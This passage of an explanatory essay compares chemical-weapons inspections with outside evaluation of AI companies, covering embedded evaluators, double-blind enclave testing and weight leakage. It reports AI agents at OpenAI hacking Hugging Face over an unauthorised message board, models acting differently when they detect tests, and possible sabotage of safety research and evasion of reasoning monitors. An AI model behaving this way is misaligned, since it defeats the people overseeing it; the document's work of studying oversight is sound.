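Once the lottery numbers have determined which records are in the sample, Norbeck's evaluator has to go on site to read them. OPCW inspectors do similar work at chemical plants, under rules that limit how long they stay and let the host cover sensitive items.

### A routine chemical inspection, from notice to departure

The Verification Annex sets different limits for different classes of plant.

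| Class | Minimum notice before arrival | Longest stay | Access to records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | Inspectors may see what they need to check that nobody has diverted the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | Only if the inspectors and the host government agree that it would help |
| Other chemical production facilities | 120 hours | 24 hours | As for Schedule 3 |

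Inspectors stay longer at Schedule 2 plants because they have to check exact quantities. At the other two classes of plant, they mainly check that the plant matches its declaration and shows no sign of making Schedule 1 chemicals. The two sides can agree to extend any visit.

The host government has an hour to acknowledge the notice, and its officials escort the team. At the plant, managers brief the inspectors on the site, its work and its safety rules. The briefing may last no more than three hours and does not count towards the time limit, so a long briefing does not shorten the inspection.

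On the tour, inspectors follow the chemicals through the plant. At a Schedule 2 site they can look at the stores, the feed pipes, the control equipment, the waste treatment and the outside of the reaction vessels. They look for things that do not fit the declared product, such as unusually corrosion-resistant pipes or more protective equipment than the work requires. If they want a photograph, the host takes it for them.

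They then compare the records with what they have seen. Suppose a plant started the year with 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol, bought 60 tonnes and had 8 tonnes left at the end. It should have used 57 tonnes. If its production logs account for only 54, the managers have to explain the other three.

Inspectors may interview any of the plant's staff, but a government representative sits in and can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists that it is relevant, the inspectors put the question in writing and the government has to reply. The inspectors can record any refusal in their report. Before leaving, they go through their preliminary findings with the host and hand over a written copy and a list of everything they are taking away. Both sides must finish this within 24 hours of the end of the inspection.

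### What the host may hide, and what it owes in return

Part X of the Verification Annex lists ways for a host to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The measures were designed for challenge inspections, in which one state accuses another, but hosts may also use them on routine visits to the other chemical production facilities. At every kind of site, the Confidentiality Annex lets the host point out anything it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The OPCW's inspectors must consider how the host suggests protecting it and be no more intrusive than their task requires.

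| Measure | Example at a chemical plant | Equivalent at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Removing papers | Locking away customer contracts before a tour of the offices | Leaving some folders out of the evaluator's account |
| Covering equipment | Putting a sheet over a custom-built valve | Masking details of the model's architecture |
| Logging off computers | Blanking the screens that display reaction temperatures | Having a company engineer run the evaluator's log searches |
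| Limiting analysis | Setting an instrument to report only listed chemicals | Using a program that reports only whether transcripts contain items on an agreed list |
| Selecting rooms at random | Letting inspectors choose 10 of 50 rooms | Letting the evaluator choose which transcripts to read |
| Admitting one inspector | Sending one person into a sensitive workshop | Showing a file to one named evaluator |

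The treaty allows the last measure only in exceptional cases.

A host that hides an item from inspectors must still make every reasonable effort to show that the item has an innocent purpose, but the host chooses how. It might lift one corner of a cover or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. A company that does not want to show a reaction vessel could demonstrate that the pipes leading to it carry only water.

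With random selection, unlike the other measures, the host gives up control over which rooms the inspectors see. If a plant had hidden illegal work in one of its 50 rooms, inspectors who chose ten at random would have a 20% chance of finding it. If the work took up five rooms, they would have a 69% chance of entering at least one. The host must not be able to move anything after the inspectors choose.

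### What practice inspections found

Governments tried out inspections at their own sites while they were still negotiating the treaty. From the late 1980s, British officials ran practice challenge inspections at sensitive military sites. They concluded that hosts could protect legitimate secrets by managing inspectors' access within a site rather than shutting them out. In the 1990s Britain also held practice inspections at biological sites, including commercial ones, and reached a similar conclusion.

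The Monsanto trial illustrates the limits of individual measures. The engineer learned trade secrets both by looking around the plant and by reading its records, so covering the equipment or removing the records alone would have left other secrets exposed. An escort who kept the engineer to the declared purpose of the visit might have prevented more of the damage than either measure.

In all these trials, the hosts wanted the inspection to succeed, but a hostile host can use the same measures to waste time. In January 1991, American and British experts visited four Soviet biological institutes that were secretly part of a weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who helped prepare the deception, later wrote that the hosts planned long speeches and meals to leave the visitors less time to look around. At one institute, the hosts said that the light in a test chamber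 had failed, then tried to stop a British visitor from using a torch. Each excuse might have been true, but together they made the visitors more suspicious, and the delegation left convinced that the Soviet Union was still working on biological weapons.

The three-hour limit on briefings prevents one of these tactics. An agreement with an AI company needs similar limits, because an engineer who is always in a meeting can obstruct an evaluator as effectively as one who refuses access.

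### How well the measures would work at an AI company

The company can reasonably leave folders out of the evaluator's account if both sides have agreed beforehand on which categories to exclude. It should also list the title or general subject of each excluded folder. Otherwise the evaluator cannot tell whether a folder contains legal advice or embarrassing test results.

A company can usually mask a model's architecture without hindering the evaluator much. It could replace each model's size and design with a code. The evaluator could then see when two test runs used the same design without learning what it was. But masking can hide a problem when a safety claim depends on the architecture. For example, many companies monitor their models by reading the reasoning that the models write out before answering. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, this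 monitoring would miss more, and an evaluator who knew nothing about the design might not realise it.

When a company engineer runs the log searches, the evaluator can see the results without having open access to a database that holds other secrets. But the engineer could search an incomplete copy of the logs. To check, the evaluator could have someone use the model through ordinary staff accounts on 30 occasions and note the times. All 30 sessions should appear in the search. If the company had removed a random 10% of its sessions, this check would have a 96% chance of detecting the removal. It would not detect the removal of records from just one secret project.

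A program that searches for items on an agreed list protects even more, since the evaluator need not see the transcripts. But it can only find what someone thought to put on the list, so the evaluator should also read some complete transcripts and choose them itself. A company that picks the transcripts will naturally pick ones that make sense to outsiders, which are likely to be the ones where the model behaved well.

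Showing a file to only one evaluator reduces the chance of a leak, but nobody else can correct that person's mistakes. Two named evaluators, as in Norbeck's confidentiality agreement, are safer for any finding that could change the conclusion.

Evaluators should be able to choose which staff they interview and talk to them alone. The chemical rules are a poor model here. A plant worker can explain a pipe with an official in the room, but an AI researcher is unlikely to say that a manager ignored a bad result while the manager's lawyer takes notes. If evaluators interview more people than they need, the company will find it harder to work out who raised a concern. Staff may accidentally reveal a trade secret in a private interview, but the evaluators have already agreed in writing to protect it.

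### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes much further than a visit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment and workspace in its offices. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the fullest account of the terms, reports that the six can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems about as freely as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks (the dangers of a model pursuing goals that people did not intend).

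Anthropic withholds a few predefined categories of information from evaluators, including customer data, privileged communications with its lawyers, and the architecture of its models. It explains that evaluators also work with other companies, that a leak about architecture would be damaging, and that this information seldom bears on risk. When it does, Anthropic can approve sharing it.

Only this small team, which works under an enforceable contract, gets access. It must keep its work separate from the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The team can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain kinds of information.

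Anthropic puts evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what evaluators need to answer a narrow question. The middle tier gives them more information, and the highest gives them access close to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier so far.

The closest counterpart in chemical weapons inspection is the presence of OPCW inspectors at the plants that destroyed old weapons, where they stayed on site while the plant was running. Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Evaluators who use the company's tools every day are more likely to narrow that gap than those who visit for four days.

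The ban on customer data is the most serious restriction, because customers' conversations are the obvious source of the unobserved behaviour that Chiodo wants auditors to sample. METR may be able to study how Anthropic's own staff use the models, but programmers and researchers are not typical users. A random sample of customers' conversations with identifying details removed, like the one in Norbeck's agreement, would provide some of the missing evidence.

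Anthropic also decides whether to approve requests for architecture details. It could more easily show good faith if it had to answer within a few days and give a reason for any refusal.

### What earlier evaluators learned from less access

Other evaluators have worked with much less. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it received an unredacted copy and 110 pages of extra material, according to 春夏冬. It then asked more than 70 questions over two months, which Anthropic answered. For a review in October 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Chemical inspectors rely on much the same kinds of records and interviews, but they also tour the site.

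In a pilot from February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can miss a plan that the model considered and dropped.

From August to October, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

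METR's team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, but other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. More access might not have narrowed that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the published version could be interpreted in several ways, even by Anthropic's own researchers.

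In other cases, private evidence did change an evaluator's view. METR read an unpublished version of Anthropic's August risk report, which described past examples of worrying behaviour by the company's models and how its monitoring systems responded. METR concluded that two ways models might sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. It did this work before the October terms applied.

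METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Someone who could see only the public report would have had less reason to question Anthropic's judgement.

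### Why testing the final model may be too late

The case for permanently keeping evaluators inside a company rests on when problems arise. Until recently, outsiders usually tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly pursue goals that their developers did not intend, gives three reasons why this is not enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

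The company may have been using the model internally for months before the final test. In that time, a model with bad goals could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and an outsider cannot test those by sending questions to the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

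Apollo's main example is an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents worked together over several days, using a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. According to Apollo, the problem arose long before the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it.

This is a good argument against relying on final tests, but it does not prove that an embedded evaluator would have stopped the hack. A handful of people cannot watch every training run, and OpenAI's far larger staff did not prevent it. An on-site evaluator might have noticed beforehand, though, that nobody was monitoring the agents' communications. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

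A short visit can be enough to reconstruct an incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to understand the agents' behaviour. Such a visit works only if the company noticed the incident and kept the records.

In separate work on reviewing training runs, Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training than outsiders could learn. It argues that outsiders can specialise in detecting deceptive models and spread the cost of that expertise across several companies. They could also examine sensitive details and report only their conclusion. Apollo acknowledges that such reviews are economically viable only if they become normal across the industry.

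In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, argues for a broader role for outsiders. Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, so outsiders should investigate the open questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as they can. An embedded team is well placed to do this because it can follow up something odd that no declaration mentions. But when a company has published a precise declaration, someone still needs to check it, and an evaluator busy with its own research might neglect this less interesting work.

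### Cost, security and closeness

Putting six people in each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 full-time evaluators. Companies of this size can afford that, but few people have the necessary skills, and they are also in demand elsewhere. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Smaller developers could manage with short visits, as most chemical plants do.

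On security, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven risks of giving outsiders access. The paper is from RUSI, a British defence think tank, and had Google's support. Besides theft of the model, the risks include:

- stolen login details
- accidental exposure of data
- tampering with the model
- access that continues after the job has ended

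Embedding evaluators keeps files on Anthropic's equipment and out of METR's own infrastructure, which attackers probed in May. But a thief who took over an embedded evaluator's account could reach far more than one with a key to a single model. The company should therefore monitor these accounts for theft as closely as its own staff's accounts, but keep the monitoring records from the managers whose work the evaluators are checking.

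The hardest problem is that evaluators may grow too close to the people they evaluate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, and METR is not really independent. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

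METR's recent reviews criticise Anthropic's monitoring and question its view of a threshold, but METR wrote them before its team had spent long in Anthropic's offices. Sharing a workplace for years could make criticism harder.

Embedded examiners can be reluctant to challenge the company they oversee, a problem that has arisen in bank supervision, which Anthropic cites as a precedent for embedding. Carmen Segarra worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as an examiner inside Goldman Sachs until the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. In 2014, journalists published her secret recordings of meetings in which some colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed rejected her allegations. The New York Fed's examiners had legal powers that METR lacks.

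Evaluators could reduce the danger by moving their staff between companies every year or two, with a gap between postings to protect each company's secrets. They could also send in a second team, with no ties to the first, to repeat part of its work. But after each rotation, the new evaluator may need months to learn the company's systems.

### Five days at Norbeck

Norbeck is small enough for a visit. Its evaluator gives 48 hours' notice and sends five people, three of them biologists. Norbeck fingerprints its records the day before they arrive, and a lottery draw that evening selects 60 recorded failures and 15 successes. The biologists read these and the 20 crashed runs, 95 records in total. At half an hour each, this takes the three of them about two days.

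| Day | What the evaluators do | What Norbeck protects |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Attend a briefing of up to three hours, then watch a harmless practice task go through the whole test, from prompt to score | A code replaces the model's architecture in every diagram |
| Tuesday | Start reading the 95 records | The records stay on an offline computer in a secure room |
| Wednesday | Finish the records; interview six employees in private; watch an engineer search the logs | The search results leave out user names |
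| Thursday | Follow up unanswered questions | The contents of the training data |
| Friday | Go through the written preliminary findings with Norbeck | Notes on hazardous methods stay in the secure room |

The records match their fingerprints, and the biologists agree with the scores. The 20 runs listed as crashed did crash, before the model had given any answers.

On Wednesday, one of the employees mentions that the web search tool returned blank pages for an afternoon. The testing program did not count this as a crash, so Norbeck never excluded or repeated the runs. A log search shows that 30 recorded failures came from that afternoon. Four of them were in the biologists' sample, where they had looked like ordinary failures. If the model had solved all 30 with a working tool, its score would have been 130 of 500, or 26%.

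On Thursday, the evaluators examine the re-run, where the model solved 30% of their new tasks but only 20% of Norbeck's. Safety training may have taught the model to refuse tasks like Norbeck's, so they ask to see the safety-training data. Norbeck refuses because a competitor could learn a great deal from the selection of examples. It offers instead a signed statement that the data contains no test tasks. The evaluators reject this because they would only be trusting another claim by Norbeck.

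They agree on a search instead. The evaluators first confirm that the data file is the right one by checking its fingerprint against the training log. They then reword 30 of Norbeck's tasks, and Norbeck adds these to a copy of the file to test whether the search program can find them. The program finds 28. Norbeck then runs it on all 500 original tasks while the evaluators watch, without counting the planted examples. For tasks with a close match in the training data, the screen shows only each task's number.

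The model failed all 40 such tasks, and none of these failures happened on the afternoon when the search tool was broken. Norbeck's proposed statement would therefore have been wrong, perhaps because nobody had checked. But the matches explain little of the gap. If the model had solved 30% of the 40 tasks, as it did with the new ones, it would have had 12 more successes and scored about 22%.

If the model could have solved both the 30 tasks from the bad afternoon and the 40 from the training data, it would have scored 170 of 500, or 34%, just under Norbeck's limit of 35%. Repeating the 30 runs costs $360, at $12 each, so Norbeck repeats them overnight while the evaluators' engineer watches. The model solves seven, which brings its corrected score to 107 of 500. Even if it could have solved all 40 of the other tasks, it would have reached only 29%.

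On Friday, the evaluators record the refusal, the search that replaced it and the two planted tasks that the search missed. Norbeck checks the facts, agrees to correct its declaration and then cancels the evaluators' accounts before they leave the building.

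## Re-testing a model while both sides keep their secrets

To re-run Norbeck's test, the evaluator had to send 200 unpublished tasks to a model on Norbeck's servers and trust Norbeck's promise not to log them. Running the test on the evaluator's own machines would have required Norbeck to hand over the model's weights. A chemical inspector's instrument can also reveal a plant's secrets, but the inspector has no secret questions to protect.

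### How inspectors analyse a chemical sample

An inspector cannot tell what is in a tank by looking at it, and the plant's records may be wrong. A sample can show whether the tank holds a listed chemical that the plant did not declare. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a US government bulletin for companies facing inspection, describes the usual steps:

1. Plant staff draw the sample, where possible, while the inspectors and government officials watch.
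2. The inspectors divide it into eight portions. They use two on site, leave one with the host government, put one in joint custody and keep four in case outside laboratories need them.
3. They prepare a portion with solvents and inject a little into a gas chromatograph. This turns the mixture into vapour and pushes it through a long, thin tube. Different chemicals take different times to come out, so the mixture separates.
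4. Each chemical passes into a mass spectrometer, which breaks its molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses. The pattern of masses helps to identify the chemical.
5. A program compares each pattern with the OPCW's database. It counts a match of more than 80% as an identification and displays only the chemicals the inspectors are looking for.

The inspectors also run clean solvent and a known mixture through the instrument to show that it is uncontaminated and working. The instrument can detect a listed chemical at 1 to 10 parts per million but does not measure how much is there.

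This is a blinded analysis because the last step limits what the inspectors can see. In "open" mode, they can look at everything in the sample and compare it with commercial libraries of ordinary chemicals.

Even in blinded mode, the instrument records the whole sample before the program filters it, so the plant's secrets depend on the software and on what happens to the laptop afterwards. The matches can also reveal information, because a good chemist might work out which reaction the plant was using from traces of listed chemicals that had formed as by-products. Several early analyses found such traces.

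### False matches and missing chemicals

According to a leaked US diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008), the OPCW told the US that 11 of its first 18 inspections with sampling produced a match with the database. In ten of those, at least one match was false. The other inspection found a listed chemical that the plant had not declared.

False matches happen because different chemicals can break into similar fragments. In eight of the ten cases, inspectors identified the false match by checking how long the chemical had taken to pass through the tube or by examining its pattern more closely. In the other two, they needed a commercial library, and the hosts agreed to give up some secrecy and let them use it to clear the plant of suspicion. The OPCW was also working on a mode in which the program could search a commercial library while the analysis stayed blinded.

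The opposite error, missing a chemical that is present, is harder to notice. According to OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-Up Period* (2008), inspectors at one plant found that the database had no data on three of the four Schedule 2 chemicals the plant had declared, so a blinded instrument could not have identified those three. By the end of 2024 the database held mass patterns for 4,711 chemicals, but a new weapon might still be missing. The family of nerve agents used against Sergei Skripal in 2018 was not added to the treaty's schedules until 2020.

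A program that grades an AI test may mark a fluent plan as correct even though it would fail in a laboratory, or it may overlook a dangerous answer. The evaluator should therefore also read a sample of the answers.

### Why sampling stayed rare

The treaty says that inspectors "shall" take samples at Schedule 2 plants and "may" do so at Schedule 3 and other chemical plants. For the first nine years they hardly ever did. Besides the companies' fears for their secrets, Manley blamed the equipment, which weighed 300 to 500 kg and had to travel on passenger airlines. Companies wanted sampling only as a last resort, but inspectors would still have had to bring the equipment to every inspection, and would seldom have used it.

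Regular sampling began with a trial in September 2006. By March 2008, inspectors had sampled 13 Schedule 2 plants in 13 countries and found no sign of undeclared production. Eleven of the 13 hosts accepted open mode, which suggests that many companies' fears had eased. Each inspection needed two extra chemists and cost about €15,000 more than usual.

The OPCW planned to increase sampling gradually, to as many as 12 inspections in 2009. But the number of inspections with sampling fell from 11 in 2015 to six in 2019, before the pandemic, and to zero in 2021 and 2022. In 2024, OPCW inspectors took samples on six of their 200 industry inspections. They visited 42 Schedule 2 plants that year, where the treaty makes sampling compulsory, so they sampled at most one in seven of those plants.

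The United States had argued against routine sampling. In the 2008 cable, it said inspectors should give a reason specific to the plant and first consider less intrusive methods. The OPCW replied that the treaty's wording was reason enough. The American position would protect plants from unnecessary intrusion, but it would make a request for a sample look like an accusation. AI evaluators can avoid implying suspicion by re-running part of every important test.

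American law also forbids sending a US plant's samples abroad for analysis. If an on-site result is unclear, the treaty requires at least two OPCW-approved laboratories to examine the sample. In 2006 the United States had exactly two, an army laboratory in Maryland and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and both belonged to the government whose compliance was in question. The ban keeps trade secrets in the country, but other governments have to trust American laboratories. An AI company that insists on running every test on its own computers asks its evaluator for similar trust.

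### How a secure enclave works

Whoever controls an ordinary computer can read its memory and run a different program from the one a customer requested. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that makes both much harder. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how.

The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip. The chip uses this secret to derive a private key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

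Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave puts in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. A technician who opened the machine and read its memory would find only scrambled data.

The chip also has to show which software the enclave is running. In a process called attestation, the system takes a digital fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs a report listing the fingerprints. The user supplies a random number to include in the report, so the operator cannot pass off an old report as new. The report also contains a fresh public key from the enclave, which lets the user set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

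Attestation does not make the software trustworthy, because an enclave could correctly report that it was running a program that copied every question to Norbeck. The users therefore need to read the program's source code and confirm that the enclave is running that code. They can confirm this if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same code gets an identical file with the same fingerprint.

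Two parties who distrust each other can then share an enclave. Trask and colleagues use the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They agree on a program that compares their two numbers, reports whose is larger and deletes both. Each millionaire checks the attestation before sending a number.

An AI test is harder because the code may be secret too. The software that runs a model can reveal the model's design, and the evaluator's code can reveal how the evaluator tests. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive parts of its code. A checking program then confirms that the hidden code uses only operations from an approved list, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and none that could send data out of the enclave.

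### Google's double-blind test

In 2026, Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or the nonprofit OpenMined, reported the first use of this method on a company's secret model and an outsider's secret questions. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with questions from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

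The MLCommons questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. OpenMined's software, PySyft, managed the exchange.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. The company and the evaluator agree to run a test and prepare the model, the questions and their code.
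2. One of them rents the enclave and starts it. This party can switch it off but has no other special power.
3. Both check the attestation report.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and questions to develop it with.
5. Each uploads its secret material and code through an encrypted connection.
6. Each reviews the other's code, apart from any hidden parts, and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
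7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the two agreed on.

In the first test, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and had its staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. Google could therefore fix a problem the evaluators found only after they described it.

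A company with the power to switch off the enclave could stop a test it suspected was going badly and blame a fault. The two sides should therefore record every interrupted run, as Norbeck did with its 20 crashes.

### How much the evaluators still had to trust Google

The test fell short of the full procedure in three ways. First, AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code and that the approved list could not cover it all. Google runs Gemini with its own software, and rebuilding that from open-source parts would have taken too much work. Second, the enclave's operating system was open source, but outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds because these included private signing keys. Third, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report.

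These gaps matter more together than separately. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud operator and the chip's manufacturer do not conspire against them. Intel and NVIDIA made the chips here, but Google ran the cloud and supplied the model, some of the hidden code, the building and the signature on the report. Google had little reason to cheat in a public demonstration with a small model, but it might have more if a bad result could delay an important release. For such a test, the two sides should rent the enclave from a different cloud company and have someone independent verify the attestation.

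Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the test is evidence that the method can work but not that Gemini is safe. They also did not compare the results with those from an ordinary run of the same questions, which would have spoiled the questions. An evaluator could make that comparison with questions it was ready to retire.

Still, the test was a large advance on a 2024 pilot in which Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute tried an earlier version of the system. The pilot used GPT-2, which OpenAI had made public in 2019, and five rows of a public set of biology questions, so neither side risked revealing a secret. In 2026 Google put the weights of a commercial model into the enclave, and MLCommons supplied questions that would be worth much less if they leaked.

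Encryption added little to the computing time. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort, and these should become easier once companies can reuse standard contracts and software. Larger models also pose a technical problem because they need many chips with secure connections between them. The team has not yet tried such a setup.

### Testing what happens inside the model

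In Google's test, the evaluators saw only the model's answers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, a 2025 paper by Tlaie and Farrell, compares relying on answers alone to doing biology without a microscope. Evaluators could learn more from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. The paper distinguishes four levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Example of a test |
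|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send questions and read answers | Try to talk the model into breaking its rules |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as activations | Look for a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis without copying the weights | Retrain a copy to see whether dangerous knowledge returns |
| White-box | Examine everything, including the weights | Do all of this on the evaluator's own machines |

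The third level is the most promising for outside evaluators, because the weights can stay in an enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a design in which secure hardware holds the model, a standard interface lets evaluators measure its internal workings without seeing the weights, and a controlled exit limits what information leaves. According to the paper, the hardware is ready for use, but someone still has to build the interface and show that it works.

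Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested part of this idea on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that Pour Demain ran the model in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 chips and recorded its activations with a tool from the AI Security Institute. Encryption slowed this work by 33 to 38%, compared with 5 to 7% for ordinary use. Tinfoil, which published the account, sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used. GLM-5.1's weights were already public, so the experiment tested speed and feasibility without putting any company's secrets at risk.

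The tool causes most of the extra delay. Normally, the main processor records a long sequence of instructions once, and the AI chips replay it for each new piece of text. The tool has to interrupt the sequence to copy the activations, so the processor sends the instructions one at a time. In an enclave, the system encrypts the traffic between the processor and the AI chips, and many small messages take longer than a few large ones.

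The 33 to 38% figure also excludes the time added by the interruptions. In one set of timings, running the model normally without encryption took 0.445 seconds. Adding the tool raised this to 1.567 seconds, and adding encryption as well raised it to 2.168, so looking inside the model in an enclave took almost five times as long as running it normally. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect a better version of the tool to save some of this time by interrupting only the layers that the evaluator wants to examine.

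### How results can leak the weights

Activations can reveal the weights that produced them. Suppose a layer has two weights, multiplies each by an input and adds the results. If the inputs 1 and 0 give 3, and the inputs 0 and 1 give 5, the weights are 3 and 5. The same step in a real layer might have 6,000 inputs, but someone who saw the exact inputs and outputs for 6,000 sufficiently different examples could solve for all its weights.

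Even ordinary access can leak some weights. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models through the company's public interface for less than $20 in queries. OpenAI then changed the interface to make this harder.

The simplest defence is to limit how much data leaves the enclave. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.1 fills about 744 gigabytes, so copying it out under a limit of 10 megabytes a day would take about 204 years. But the limit would also slow the export of activations. A model with 80 layers that each produce 6,000 two-byte numbers generates about 1 megabyte of activations for every word or part of a word, so exporting them for a single long answer could use up the limit for months.

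The evaluator therefore has to analyse the activations inside the enclave and take out only the conclusions. A program might score each of 500 answers for how strongly the activations seemed to indicate a dangerous topic, and the scores would fill a few kilobytes. As with the blinded chemical instrument, the inspectors see only the part of the full measurement they need to answer their question.

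A dishonest evaluator could still hide pieces of the weights in the last digits of the scores. The company can prevent most such leaks by reviewing the program and rounding its results. It should also limit the number of questions, because a competitor can train a cheaper model to imitate the answers without seeing the weights. Hurel and colleagues list this kind of "capability reconstruction" as a separate risk from theft.

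Strict limits on data access make unexpected results harder to investigate. The OPCW acknowledges that restricted mode can prevent its chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample. AI evaluators will sometimes need more data to explain an odd score, so the agreement should let them request it and specify who decides whether to grant the request. The company could offer further analysis inside the enclave before considering whether to release more data.

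### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken into enclaves many times. Some attacks exploit flaws in the chip's design, while others infer secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. Manufacturers have fixed many of these weaknesses with updates.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025, university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems, including keys used for attestation, with equipment costing less than $1,000. With a stolen attestation key, an operator could forge a report that an unprotected machine was a secure enclave. Intel and AMD do not promise that their enclaves will withstand this kind of attack.

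The greatest danger therefore comes from whoever controls the building. The evaluator's questions are at risk if the AI company controls it, and the model's weights are at risk if the evaluator does. A neutral data centre with cameras and seals on the machines would make an attack by either side much harder. OPCW inspectors who share a laboratory with other people similarly seal their instrument whenever they leave it unattended.

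### A model may recognise the test

Even a perfect enclave can't hide the questions from the model, which has to process them and may detect that it is being tested. The chemical comparison is weakest here, because a model, like a plant manager but unlike a sample of solvent, can behave differently during an inspection. A model that detects a test might refuse more requests than usual, show less ability than it has or behave unusually well.

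Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues asked several models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that it can. The models they tested took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested than when they did not. That month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

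By July 2026 the problem was common enough to affect ordinary safety work. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) described this behaviour as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". They called for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and for secure access so that independent evaluators can run them.

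An enclave can make a test less realistic. Norbeck's test lets the model search the web, but every search would send part of a secret question outside the enclave. The two sides could instead put a saved copy of selected web pages in the enclave, but if searches never returned anything recent, the model might infer that the situation was artificial.

More realistic questions help, and evaluators with access to the model's activations can also compare those on obvious tests with those on ordinary requests and look for a pattern that separates the two. They can then subtract that pattern while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes.

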